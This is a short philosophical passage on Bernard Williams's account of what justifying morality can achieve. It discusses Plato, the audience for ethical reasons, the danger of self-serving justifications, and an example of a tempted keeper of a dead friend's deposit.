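Looking for a justification of morality may seem pointless if laws can deal with most amoralists and arguments can't reach the rest. Williams asks what we expected a justification to do. He imagines a professor who has an excellent argument against the men who come to arrest him, and asks what good it will do when they break down the door and smash his spectacles. According to Williams, Plato saw this difficulty and thought that reason had to be made into a force. Plato also believed that everyone is inclined to break out of the ethical order and that few people can understand why they shouldn't, so those few would have to rule the others.

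Williams thinks that when we address a justification to a community whose members already care about one another, its purpose is to give reasons to people who are disposed to listen, and so to help keep that disposition alive. It isn't meant "to control the enemies of the community or its shirkers". The person who asks why she should be moral also needn't be an amoralist. Williams says that she may well be someone inside ethical life who is considering what reasons she has for being there.

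An argument that starts from the heirs' need is useless against a man who gives their need no weight, but it isn't circular or empty when addressed to someone who already cares about it. The risk is that people who already care will accept any justification that flatters them. Slave owners, for example, gave one another reasons for living as they did. So it matters whether the reasons are good, and people who already care have to be willing to hear that they have been caring about the wrong things, or about too few people.

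Suppose the dead friend had left his money with a different person, who is honest but tired and short of cash. She finds the heirs insufferable, nobody else knows about the deposit, and she has begun to wonder whether her scruples just come from how her parents raised her. She might read Hume, Foot or Scanlon and use what she finds there to decide what to do with the money.
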